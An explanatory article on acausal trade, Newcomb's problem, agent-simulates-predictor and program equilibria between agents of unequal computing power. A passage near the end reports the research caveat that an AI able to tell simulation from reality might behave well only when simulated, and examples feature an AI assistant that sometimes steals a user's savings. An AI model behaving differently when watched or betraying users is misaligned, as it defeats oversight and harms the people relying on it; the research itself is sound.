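# Agent-simulates-predictor problems and acausal trade between agents of unequal power

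## Trade without contact, and what unequal power means

Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, in which each acts on what it expects the other to do. Neither can check whether the other delivered, and no court or reputation enforces the bargain. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and in particular from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two isolated players each do better by defecting (acting selfishly) whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

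The easiest partner to deal with is a copy of oneself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two identical deterministic programs playing a single round of a game in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Because the programs are identical and face the same situation, they make the same move, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. A program that cooperates therefore gets 2 without having affected the other.

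Trading partners need not be copies of each other. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents in different universes who want different things. All of them might gain if each pursued a mixture of everyone's goals in its own universe, but they cannot talk and nothing enforces an agreement, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. How separate the parties must be is partly a matter of definition. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, reserves the word "fully" for parties who never interact, even after they have chosen, such as an agent and its copy in another universe rather than in the next room. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the phenomenon looks the same in both cases and only the circumstances differ.

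A party has reason to join such an arrangement only if what each party expects of the other depends on what the other would really do. Suppose giving means losing 1 unit of value and receiving means gaining 3. If the partner is equally likely to give whatever the first party does, the first party simply loses 1 by giving. Now suppose the partner predicts fairly well, and gives 90% of the time to a party that gives and 10% of the time to one that doesn't. Giving then goes with an 80-percentage-point higher chance of receiving 3, which is worth 2.4, more than the 1 given up. With these payoffs, giving is worthwhile only if the gap between the two probabilities is more than a third. The same calculation applies to the partner, which can keep its 1 if the first party would have given anyway.

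This is why the choice of decision theory matters here. In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Armstrong points out that an agent who counts only the causal effects of its acts will never cooperate with someone it cannot affect, and that others would be foolish to cooperate with such an agent because it would not cooperate in return.

Even if the logic holds, distant strangers may not be able to form the right expectations about each other. An agent that knows nothing specific about its partner has to weigh countless possible partners, many of whom want opposite things. The thought experiments mostly avoid this problem by stipulating that each party has a description of the other.

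### Newcomb's problem

Most of the argument about predicted choices goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). It knows that a reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

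| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One can read this as an acausal trade in which the predictor's gain is unspecified. The agent forgoes $1,000, and the predictor rewards the sacrifice it foresaw.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. The opaque box is already full or empty, and the choice cannot change the probability *p* that it is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. When critics object that one-boxers leave richer, causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*, they can concede that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance,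 while holding that one-boxing itself is irrational.

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the expected value of the outcome, given that one performs them. The act counts as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. One-boxing comes out ahead at any accuracy above 50.05%. Opponents object that an evidential reasoner chooses acts for the good news they carry, even news about things the acts don't cause.

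Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates whole policies by the beliefs the agent held before it learned its present situation. It began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats a choice as fixing the output of an algorithm. Anything else that runs that algorithm, or a logically equivalent one, gets the same output. A predictor that models the agent runs such an algorithm, so an agent that chooses to one-box also determines the prediction, and UDT therefore one-boxes.

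None of this has produced agreement. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### Acts and policies

A policy specifies what an agent will do for each thing it might learn. An act is what the agent does after learning something in particular. The distinction hardly matters in the standard Newcomb problem, because the agent learns nothing between the prediction and the choice. It does matter in a blackmail case that Soares and Fallenstein describe. A researcher has the source code of a wealthy trading program and can predict it perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the program wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only when quite sure that the program will pay.

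Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so a program that picks the best act pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A program with the policy of never paying loses nothing, because the researcher foresees its refusal and doesn't release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein also give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses policies can always adopt the policy of responding to each observation as an act-by-act chooser would, but an act-by-act chooser cannot imitate every policy.

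A case called counterfactual mugging shows the drawback of this. A predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. After heads, paying means giving away $100 for nothing. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential reasoners both refuse at that point, although both would have agreed if asked early enough. An updateless agent pays. Anyone who thinks a rational agent should never hand over money that it knows will buy nothing will count this against the theory. Much of the dispute over UDT is about whether refusing is good sense or a failure to keep to one's own best plan.

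Dai's original formulation also had a defect, which the same page explains with smaller sums. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing unless its answer matches the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. An agent that chooses its answers to heads and tails separately may say $10 if it expects that it would have said $10 for the other result. Dai fixed this by having the agent choose its entire policy at once, in this case "say $20 either way".

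Trading partners would like a conditional policy of cooperating if and only if the other party does. *Anthropic decision theory* describes a similar policy in terms of a mystical brand that compels its bearer to cooperate with every other bearer. Bearers of a different brand, however similar, get no cooperation. Such brands do not exist, but Armstrong argues that agents able to bind themselves in advance could reach the same cooperation.

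### Uncertainty about what follows from what one knows

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program an agent knows but whose output it does not. If the output depends on a coin toss the agent has not seen, thinking won't help, and the agent has to look at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, the agent already has all the information it needs to work out the answer. Uncertainty of this second kind, about facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not yet computed, is called logical uncertainty.

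Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because any statement implies a truth of arithmetic, and a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. A real reasoner who has not computed the digit would sensibly give a 7 a probability of 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm called a logical inductor that learns to assign such probabilities and refines them the longer it runs. They describe it as theoretically interesting but impractical, since it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

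Giving credence to statements that may be logically false has another odd consequence. *Logical Uncertainty*, another reference page, considers a bet on whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. Either "odd" or "even" must be a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that the bet pays a billion dollars. If an agent gives each hypothesis half its credence, the bet then seems to be worth at least $500 million. The conclusion is absurd, but the reasoning shows why it is hard to say what would happen if a mathematical fact were different.

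That matters for trade because a deterministic agent's choice is a mathematical fact. The agent's program and input determine the choice, just as the definition of pi determines its digits. One party may be unsure of the choice while another has already computed it.

### What can be unequal

"Power" can mean several things in these problems. The first is computing power, meaning how much of the other party's reasoning a party can carry out before it has to choose. In what follows, the stronger party is the one with more computing power for predicting the other.

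The strength of a party's axioms, unlike its computing power, limits what it can prove however long it runs. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. So an agent with little computing power but strong axioms may be able to prove that a predictor is always right without finding out what it predicted. An agent with a lot of computing power but weak axioms may be able to run the predictor and see its answer, but not prove that such answers can be trusted.

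*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* sets these two advantages against each other in Newcomb's problem. The agent is proof-based, meaning that it searches for proofs of what each act would yield and takes the act with the best proven result. It one-boxes in one arrangement and two-boxes in the other. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* shows that one-boxing is favoured when the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has more computing power.

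A difference in resources is separate from a difference in predictive ability. Two parties may predict each other equally well while one has a galaxy to offer and the other a planet. Prediction then poses no special difficulty, but the poorer party still has to offer something the richer one values enough to trade for, and the two have to settle how to divide the gain.

Most of the hard cases involve unequal computing power. The simplest is a one-shot exchange in which only one side can compute the other's choice. In agent simulates predictor (ASP), a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has that advantage, and formal versions also involve axioms. A related problem gives the predictor only a limited time to run the agent. In another, the inequality is between a single agent's early stage, which picks a policy, and its later stage, which has had longer to think. Computing power also determines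 what happens when two players divide ten dollars and one foresees the other's demand, and when two parties make a deal over a digit of pi that one of them has already computed. In other cases the inequality is in resources, as when one world has far more to give than another. A weak civilisation that offers a powerful AI something in return for being spared is at a disadvantage in both computing power and resources.

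The central difficulty is that the stronger party seems to gain nothing by giving in return. It has run the weaker party's program to the end and found that the weaker party gives, which now looks like a fixed mathematical fact. Giving would seem just as pointless if the program's output had been to withhold. Evidential reasoning, which favoured one-boxing, no longer helps, because the stronger party's choice gives it no new information. An updateless agent would go back to the policy that looked best before it learned the other's choice. But the stronger party worked out that choice from facts it had at the start, without observing anything, so it is not obvious which earlier state of ignorance it should return to. The weaker party can follow this argument in outline without running anyone's program. If it concludes that the stronger party will keep its resources whatever happens, it has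 no reason to give either.

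## A one-shot exchange in which only one side can compute the other's choice

Two players each choose once whether to add 1 to their own score (defect) or 3 to the other player's (cooperate). Neither cares about the other's score. In *49*, the forty-ninth episode of an interview podcast, Filan (2026) discusses this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who studies games between programs. The table lists the stronger party's payoff first.

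| | Weaker party cooperates | Weaker party defects |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger party cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Stronger party defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the stronger party runs the weaker party's program before choosing. If the output is "cooperate", the stronger party gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so it defects. If the output is "defect", it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it also defects. The weaker party can foresee this, so it expects 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. It defects, and both get 1.

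The stronger party gains nothing by computing the other's choice, because it defects whatever the result, and computing it may even do harm. Two copies of one program, neither of which computes the other's move, can each get 3 by reasoning that they will make the same move.

The stronger party gains only 1 point by defecting against a cooperator, while each party loses 2 if the bargain fails. But once the stronger party has computed the weaker party's move, it can still gain the 1 point, whereas the 2-point loss depends on what the weaker party expected beforehand.

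### Matching the move one foresees

If the stronger party now adopts the conditional policy of running the weaker party's program and making the same move, the two outcomes in which the moves differ cannot occur. The weaker party gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates and both get 3.

Oesterheld told Filan that this rule works if one player submits it and the other then writes a program in response. If both players submit it, the programs run each other in an endless loop and neither produces a move. Parties of unequal power avoid the loop because only one of them can run the other. The weaker party then has to choose a move without fully simulating the stronger.

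The stronger party gets 3 points by keeping to the policy when it could get 4. An agent that maximises its score given what it now knows may therefore fail to keep to the policy. Newcomb's problem shows this difficulty more clearly.

The weaker party needs reason to believe that the stronger party has the policy. Suppose it gives this a probability of *q* and otherwise expects the stronger party to defect regardless. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3*q* and defecting has a payoff of 1, so the weaker party should cooperate only if *q* is above one third. If mutual cooperation were worth only 1.5 to the weaker party, *q* would have to be above two thirds.

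A stronger party that knows this can take more of the gain for itself. It could defect against defectors and cooperate with cooperators only 60% of the time. The weaker party would then get 1.8 by cooperating, still more than the 1 it would get by defecting, while the stronger party would average 3.4. Oesterheld gives Filan this same split, in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates, as an example of a stable bargain between programs that can read each other. In that setting, almost any division that beats mutual defection for both players can be stable. So a conditional policy deals with the temptation to defect, but it leaves open how the parties divide the gain.

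### Reasoning about a program without running it

Program games are the formal setting for studying how a weak party could establish what a far more powerful program will do. In these games, the players submit programs that receive one another's source code and then choose the moves. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. The first solution game theorists found for the Prisoner's Dilemma was a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria extremely fragile, since two people who write slightly different versions of the program will defect against each other. The solution doesn't help unequal parties, because their programs already differ.

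Proofs work better than simulation for the weaker party, because a few lines of logic can show what a program will return even if the program takes a billion steps to finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes, among others, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate if it does. Against the copying policy the proof is short, because a program that returns its opponent's move cooperates whenever its opponent does. A weaker party with this program therefore cooperates without running the stronger party's program. The stronger party runs the weaker party's program, sees that it cooperates, and does the same.

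*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies FairBot, a program with a harder task. FairBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

If the maximum proof length is large enough, two FairBots each find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both cooperate. This result is not obvious. To prove that the second cooperates, the first would seem to need a proof that the second finds a proof about the first, and so on without end. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them at first gave either a wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

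The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true" for some statement *p*, it can prove *p* itself. Here *p* is the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument for cooperation has three steps if we ignore the limit on length for now.

1. By its code, FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Its opponent here is FairBot, so if *p* is provable, *p* is true.
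2. Step 1 follows from the code alone, so the proof system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the proof system can then prove *p*. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

Most of the work happens inside the theorem. Its proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, a standard device in logic.

1. Construct a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then *p* is true".
2. Suppose S is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof of *p*. So if S is provable, *p* is provable.
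3. By the theorem's assumption, if *p* is provable then *p* is true. So if S is provable, *p* is true.
4. But step 3 is exactly what S asserts, so the system has now proved S.
5. S is therefore provable, and by step 3, *p* is true. The system can carry out all of these steps, so it has a proof of *p*.

This argument does not depend on cooperation being the better outcome, because, as Oesterheld points out to Filan, "cooperate" and "defect" are just labels. By the same logic, a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against a copy of itself. Filan compares the arrangement to a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the designer has to choose the good prophecy.

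FairBot also never gets the 0 that goes to a lone cooperator, as long as the axioms prove only truths. If its opponent is going to defect, there is no proof that the opponent will cooperate, so FairBot defects too.

### Unequal proof budgets

Earlier work on proof-based cooperation used idealised agents that could find proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The theorem concerns a statement *p*(*k*) about a number *k*, such as "two FairBots with a limit of *k* characters cooperate with each other". Suppose a proof system can prove, for every *k*, that *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof no longer than some limit that depends on *k*. If that limit grows fast enough with *k*, the system can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* beyond some point. For FairBot the limit is *k* itself, which grows fast enough.

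Critch then extended the result to pairs of different programs with different budgets. A program is called fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that its opponent cooperates. Critch proved that two fair programs with basic budgets of *m* and *n* characters cooperate whenever *m* and *n* are both above a certain threshold. Above that threshold, even a program with a million times its opponent's budget cannot exploit that opponent, and both receive the payoff for mutual cooperation.

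The theorem does allow the weaker party to search beyond its basic budget, by an amount that depends on the length of the opponent's source code. A program with a budget of *n* has to contain *n* in its code, and proofs about the program get longer as *n* takes more digits to write. But the number of digits is small compared with *n* itself. If the proof system encodes proofs efficiently, as Critch thinks real ones could, an allowance that grows with the square of the code's length is enough. Squaring the stronger party's budget roughly doubles the number of digits needed to write it, so the weaker party's allowance grows at most about fourfold.

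Critch proved that a threshold exists but not how large it is. The length of a proof is also a poor guide to the work of finding it, because a naive search through every possible text of a given length takes time that grows exponentially with the length. If the weaker party is below the threshold, it may find no proof and defect, and then both get 1. Whether the weaker party has enough capacity therefore matters much more than how far ahead the stronger party is. The theorem also assumes that both parties reason from the same axioms, so it doesn't cover parties whose axioms differ in strength.

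FairBot's behaviour still looks odd, because it cooperates after proving that its opponent will cooperate, when defecting would seem to earn it an extra point. Critch replies that this outcome is impossible, because nothing can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it. That is a good answer for someone deciding which program to submit, since no available program would do better against FairBot, but it is less help to an agent that has found the proof and can still reconsider. FairBot does not reconsider. It is programmed to cooperate when it finds a proof, and it never compares payoffs.

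### Programs that simulate each other

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler way to keep two copying programs from simulating each other forever. Its program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent's response to it and makes the same move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program simulating it copies that move, as does each program further up the chain, until the first program cooperates too. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

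With an outright-cooperation probability of 1%, the program cooperates 1% of the time against an opponent that always defects. In the game above, that opponent would average 1.03, far less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. This safety requires more running time. Two such programs go through 99 nested simulations on average, and a smaller probability makes the chain longer. Filan finds this wasteful compared with FairBot's single proof. Oesterheld agrees but suggests that a program could recognise the pattern and skip to the end of the chain.

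The same comparison applies to the usual picture of acausal trade, in which one civilisation simulates another that is simulating the first, and so on. These nested simulations take a lot of computation and may never finish. A finite argument can do the same job with less computation because it can refer to itself, as the sentence in Löb's proof does, without containing another copy of its contents. But someone has to be able to find the argument. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program such as a large neural network, whereas one can simulate the program without understanding it.

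When the parties are unequal, the stronger can simulate the weaker, while the weaker reasons about the stronger. Oesterheld told Filan that the two kinds of program cooperate with each other. The proof-based program from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Oesterheld's simulator either cooperates outright or copies the move it sees its opponent make in simulation, so the proof-based program can prove this and both cooperate.

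Filan also objects that these programs cooperate with anything that cooperates, including a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Defecting against the rock would earn 4 instead of 3. Oesterheld is less sure that this is a mistake. A strategic opponent might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator, a second program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with the first, a third that checks behaviour towards the second, and so on. Anyone facing what looks like an unconditional cooperator might then be in a simulation run by the next program in the series, which will defect against them if they defect.

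This dispute matters to the weaker party. A program that cooperates unconditionally is the easiest kind to simulate, and it does well against the copying policy. But a stronger party that cooperates only when its own defection would be met with defection will exploit such a program. The weaker party must then make its cooperation depend on what the stronger party does, so it has to find out something about the stronger party.

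Oesterheld's program also has a problem when there are more than two players. If each program simulates two others, each of those simulates two more, and the process may never stop when the probability of cooperating outright is below one half. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program first draw a random number that limits the depth of its simulations. It then runs the others on altered random inputs, so that they draw lower limits. If all the programs share the same random numbers, almost any bargain can be stable, as long as it gives every player more than the minimum the others could force on it.

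Some bargains fail without shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Up to two defectors can take 14 each, and a pirate can hire a lawyer for one piece to protect its share. A pirate who defects on three quarters of its random draws averages more than 10 whatever the other two do. The other two detect defection at most three quarters of the time, and their punishments don't match the draws on which the pirate actually defects. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs of this general type can sustain the pirates' full cooperation. Acausal traders, who have never been in contact, would presumably have no shared random numbers either.

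In another approach, described in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players jointly observe a simulation of their interaction before they move, and the simulated players may do the same. This is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, so cooperation can be stable for the same reasons. Both players must see the result, so the approach doesn't apply when only one of them can compute anything about the other.

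### When the predictor has nothing to gain by cheating

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting. The stronger party's ability to predict the weaker party's choice gives the weaker party a reason to cooperate, but it does not restrain the stronger party. In other exchanges, only one party gains by defecting.

Cooper and colleagues describe a one-shot exchange in which a sender has $3 and can keep it or send it. Money sent doubles to $6, and the recipient can then keep everything or return $4. Without simulation, the recipient would keep everything, so the sender keeps the $3. If the sender can simulate the recipient and finds that its program always returns $4, the sender sends the money and ends up with $4, while the recipient gets $2. The sender needs no special policy to resist temptation because sending is its best move, and the recipient doesn't have to simulate anyone.

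If the recipient can use random numbers that the sender cannot foresee, one simulation is not enough to make fairness its best choice. Suppose the sender runs one simulation and sends the money if the simulated recipient is fair. A recipient that is greedy a quarter of the time receives the money three quarters of the time and keeps an average of $3 when it does. It therefore averages $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always being fair. Cooper and colleagues have the sender run two independent simulations and send the money only if the recipient is fair in both. The same recipient then averages about $1.69, and no other rate of greed earns it more than $2.

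So prediction in one direction is enough if the predictable party is the one that could gain by cheating. It doesn't matter how much more powerful the predictor is, as long as its prediction is good enough.

Predicting another agent usually takes resources. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) let one player pay to learn the other's move before choosing its own. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble gets the full $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without more information, Alice walks away and neither gains anything. In a second version, Bobble shares part of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what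 the AI will do.

It isn't stable for Alice always to check and Bobble always to cooperate. If Bobble always cooperates, Alice would rather save the $7,000 cost of checking and trust it blindly, but then Bobble would rather take the money. In the equilibrium that benefits both, each side randomizes its choice. Bobble defects 7% of the time, so blind trust costs Alice an average of $7,000 in stolen savings, the same as checking. Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, so Bobble's expected takings from defecting are one sixth of $150,000, or $25,000, the same as its share for cooperating. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

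If checking gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice checks at the same rate, because that rate only has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At a price of $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time and Alice would gain $23,750. The bad outcome, in which Bobble defects and Alice walks away, remains possible at any positive price. If Alice expects Bobble to defect, she has no reason to pay for a check that will only confirm it, and if she is going to walk away, Bobble has no reason to cooperate.

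Kovařík and colleagues generalise the favourable result to any game in which both players would do better than in every ordinary equilibrium if the predictable player could bind itself to a move in advance. In such games, the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the predictable player. If simulation takes few enough resources, the game gains an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the ordinary ones, except in some cases involving ties.

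Both players can also lose. In another of their examples, one player proposes a joint business that will earn each of them 100. The second player then protects the profits with a four-letter password. The first player can try to guess it, and gets 200 if right but goes to prison if wrong. With 456,976 possible passwords, a guess would almost certainly fail, so the business goes ahead. But if the first player can easily simulate the second, it can learn the password and take the money. The second player foresees this and turns the business down. The predictor is the one tempted to cheat, like the stronger party in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and more predictive power makes the bargain harder to reach.

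Being able to predict the other player can hurt the predictor without hurting the other player. Kovařík and colleagues give a small game in which the predictor ordinarily gets 2 and the other player gets 1. If the other player knows that the predictor will foresee its move and respond to it, it can choose a different move, and the predictor's best response then gives the predictor 1 and the other player 2. Chicken has a similar structure.

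### When the predictor learns only the odds

Alice's programmer could tell her exactly what Bobble's AI would do, but an AI with its own source of random numbers would be harder to predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the simulator learns only the probability of each move.

In this version Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will act for him. If the robot cooperates, each makes $20,000. If it defects, Bob gains $100,000 and Alice loses $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn the probability that it will cooperate. Bob does better with a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than with one that always cooperates, because Alice will still trust it when she sees the odds. By the same reasoning he can go lower. At 85% Alice expects to make $2,000 from trusting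 the robot, just enough to cover the cost of the simulation. But once she has paid that cost, she can't recover it, so she will trust any robot that gives her an expected profit, however small. Bob therefore goes down to just above 83.3%, where her expected profit is close to zero. Alice can foresee this, so she never pays for the simulation. The only equilibrium is still the one in which she walks away.

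Alice can do better if she has an option between trusting the robot fully and not trusting it at all. Suppose she can make a safer investment, which would bring each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and cost her $25,000 if it defects. Bob prefers full trust, but Alice switches to the safer option if the probability of cooperation falls below about 88%. At that level, full trust earns her nearly $6,000, which is more than the simulation costs. Bob mostly sends a robot that cooperates with about 88% probability and occasionally sends one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes invests safely without simulating it. Both profit if simulation is cheap enough.

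A reasonable alternative to full trust protects Alice here. Greater accuracy would not have given her one, since she already knew the robot's odds exactly. The same paper proves more generally that if the predicted player sees the simulator's move before responding, learning the odds never creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to the old ones. The result assumes that the predicted player never picks a response when another would be better for both. The predicted player can threaten to respond harshly to every move except one, and offer just enough on that one for the simulator to accept. The simulator then gains nothing that would make the simulation worthwhile.

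Unpredictability can also help. In the password example, a player can choose the password using a random source that the predictor cannot foresee. The predictor then learns only that every password is equally likely, so the joint business is safe again. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to build a game in which learning only the odds benefits both players, while learning the exact move does not. Private randomness can help or hurt a bargain, depending on which side it protects. In the loan example it protects a robot that sometimes steals, while in the joint business it protects the player who could be robbed.

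All of these results assume that the predictor is looking at the right program. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might hand over fake source code or change the program afterwards, and that an AI able to tell a simulation from the real interaction might behave well only in the simulation. Acausal traders are in a worse position because they aren't given any source code.

Kovařík and colleagues also point out that Newcomb's problem resembles a trust game in which one player can simulate the other, except that the predictor follows a fixed rule instead of pursuing goals. Filling the opaque box corresponds to trusting, and taking the extra $1,000 corresponds to cheating. In the standard problem, the predictor has the computing power and the agent is tempted to cheat, whereas in agent simulates predictor, the tempted agent also has the computing power.

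## Newcomb's problem with a predictor the agent can simulate

Gary Drescher proposed agent simulates predictor (ASP) in April 2010 on a mailing list about decision theory. Vladimir Slepnev published it the following year in a forum post, *Example decision theory problem*. The boxes and the sums are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power instead of running the agent's program. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to run the predictor's program in full.

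The agent simulates the predictor and learns the prediction. It then assigns that prediction a probability of 1 whichever act it considers, so two-boxing looks better by $1,000. The predictor can work this out without running a simulation, because the argument holds for either prediction. It therefore predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent sees in its simulation that the box is empty, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not simulate the predictor would get $1,000,000 if the predictor could tell that it would one-box.

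In Slepnev's problem, the predictor correctly predicts that the agent will two-box, and the agent's simulation correctly shows that prediction. Some readers of the post mistakenly thought the problem contradicted itself, because the predictor seems to foresee the agent's choice in one half of the argument and to ignore it in the other.

ASP is a trade between unequal agents in which only the stronger one has a decision to make. The predictor is the weaker party and follows a fixed rule, paying the $1 million only if it expects the agent to forgo the $1,000. The trade therefore fails entirely because of the agent's reasoning. The agent won't forgo the $1,000, so it ends up with $999,000 less than an agent that would.

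Drescher introduced the problem as a challenge to UDT of the same sort that arises in some games with several agents. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with earlier discussions of Prisoner's Dilemmas that raised a similar difficulty, which Drescher "distilled into the ASP problem". A participant in a later discussion remembered the source as a bargaining game over ten dollars, but Drescher's comment mentions only the Prisoner's Dilemma. A weaker party that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma loses if the stronger one defects, but nobody has specified what the predictor in ASP loses by filling the box for a two-boxer. ASP is therefore no guide to how much a weaker party should risk.

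### Deducing the prediction and seeing it

An agent that has run the predictor knows as much as one that can look into both boxes. Drescher's *Good and Real* describes a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box, and puts the money there only if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000 behind. UDT handles this version because it selects a policy that specifies an action for each thing the agent might see.

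Suppose the agent in ASP treats the prediction in the same way, as something it might learn. It then has four policies.

| Policy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| One-box whatever the prediction | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box whatever the prediction | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor predicted | $1,000,000 or $1,000, since either prediction would come true |
| Do the opposite of the prediction | $1,001,000 or $0, since either prediction would be wrong |

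If the predictor correctly foresees when an agent will always one-box or always two-box, then one-boxing regardless of the prediction is the best of the four policies, unless the predictor would fill the box more than 1,000 times in 1,001 for an agent that does the opposite of the prediction. UDT would choose to one-box regardless if it treated the prediction as an observation. Standard formulations of UDT don't treat it as one, because their policies specify responses only to observations, and the agent holds the prediction as a belief it has deduced.

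In a discussion of a related theory, Drescher doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between observation and calculation. If an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, its user could be said to have learned this by mathematical reasoning, which the machine carried out, or by looking at a screen. If the distinction is that unclear, a theory that disregards what the agent has seen but fully accepts what it has calculated needs some justification for treating them differently.

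### An agent that chooses by proof

Working out what an agent would do in ASP requires an exact definition of the agent. *A model of UDT without proof limits* represents the world as a program that returns the agent's payoff as a number, and the agent as a smaller program inside it. This proof-based agent knows the source code of both programs and tries to prove statements of the form "if the agent returns this act, the world returns this payoff". In the simplest example, the world returns 5 if the agent picks act 1 and 10 otherwise. The agent can see this from the code, so it picks the act that returns 10. For Newcomb's problem, the world program also contains the predictor and the boxes.

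These proofs carry a risk because, in logic, a statement "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If an agent could prove that it will not take some act, it could also prove, for any payoff, that the act yields that payoff.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this can go wrong even in the choice between 5 and 10. The agent acts on any valid proof that one act yields a certain payoff and that other acts yield no more. A separate program supplies the proofs, and it looks for a proof that act 1 yields 5 and that any other act yields at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes act 1 and receives 5, which makes the proven statement true, because its second half concerns an act the agent did not take. Since the statement is true if it is provable, it is provable by Löb's theorem, the same result that makes two FairBots cooperate, and the agent takes 5 instead of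 10 even though the proof is valid.

*A model of UDT without proof limits* guards against this by adding a second search, in which the agent looks for a proof that it will not take a particular action. If the agent finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. This would make the proven statement false, so a sound proof system has no such proof within the range of the search.

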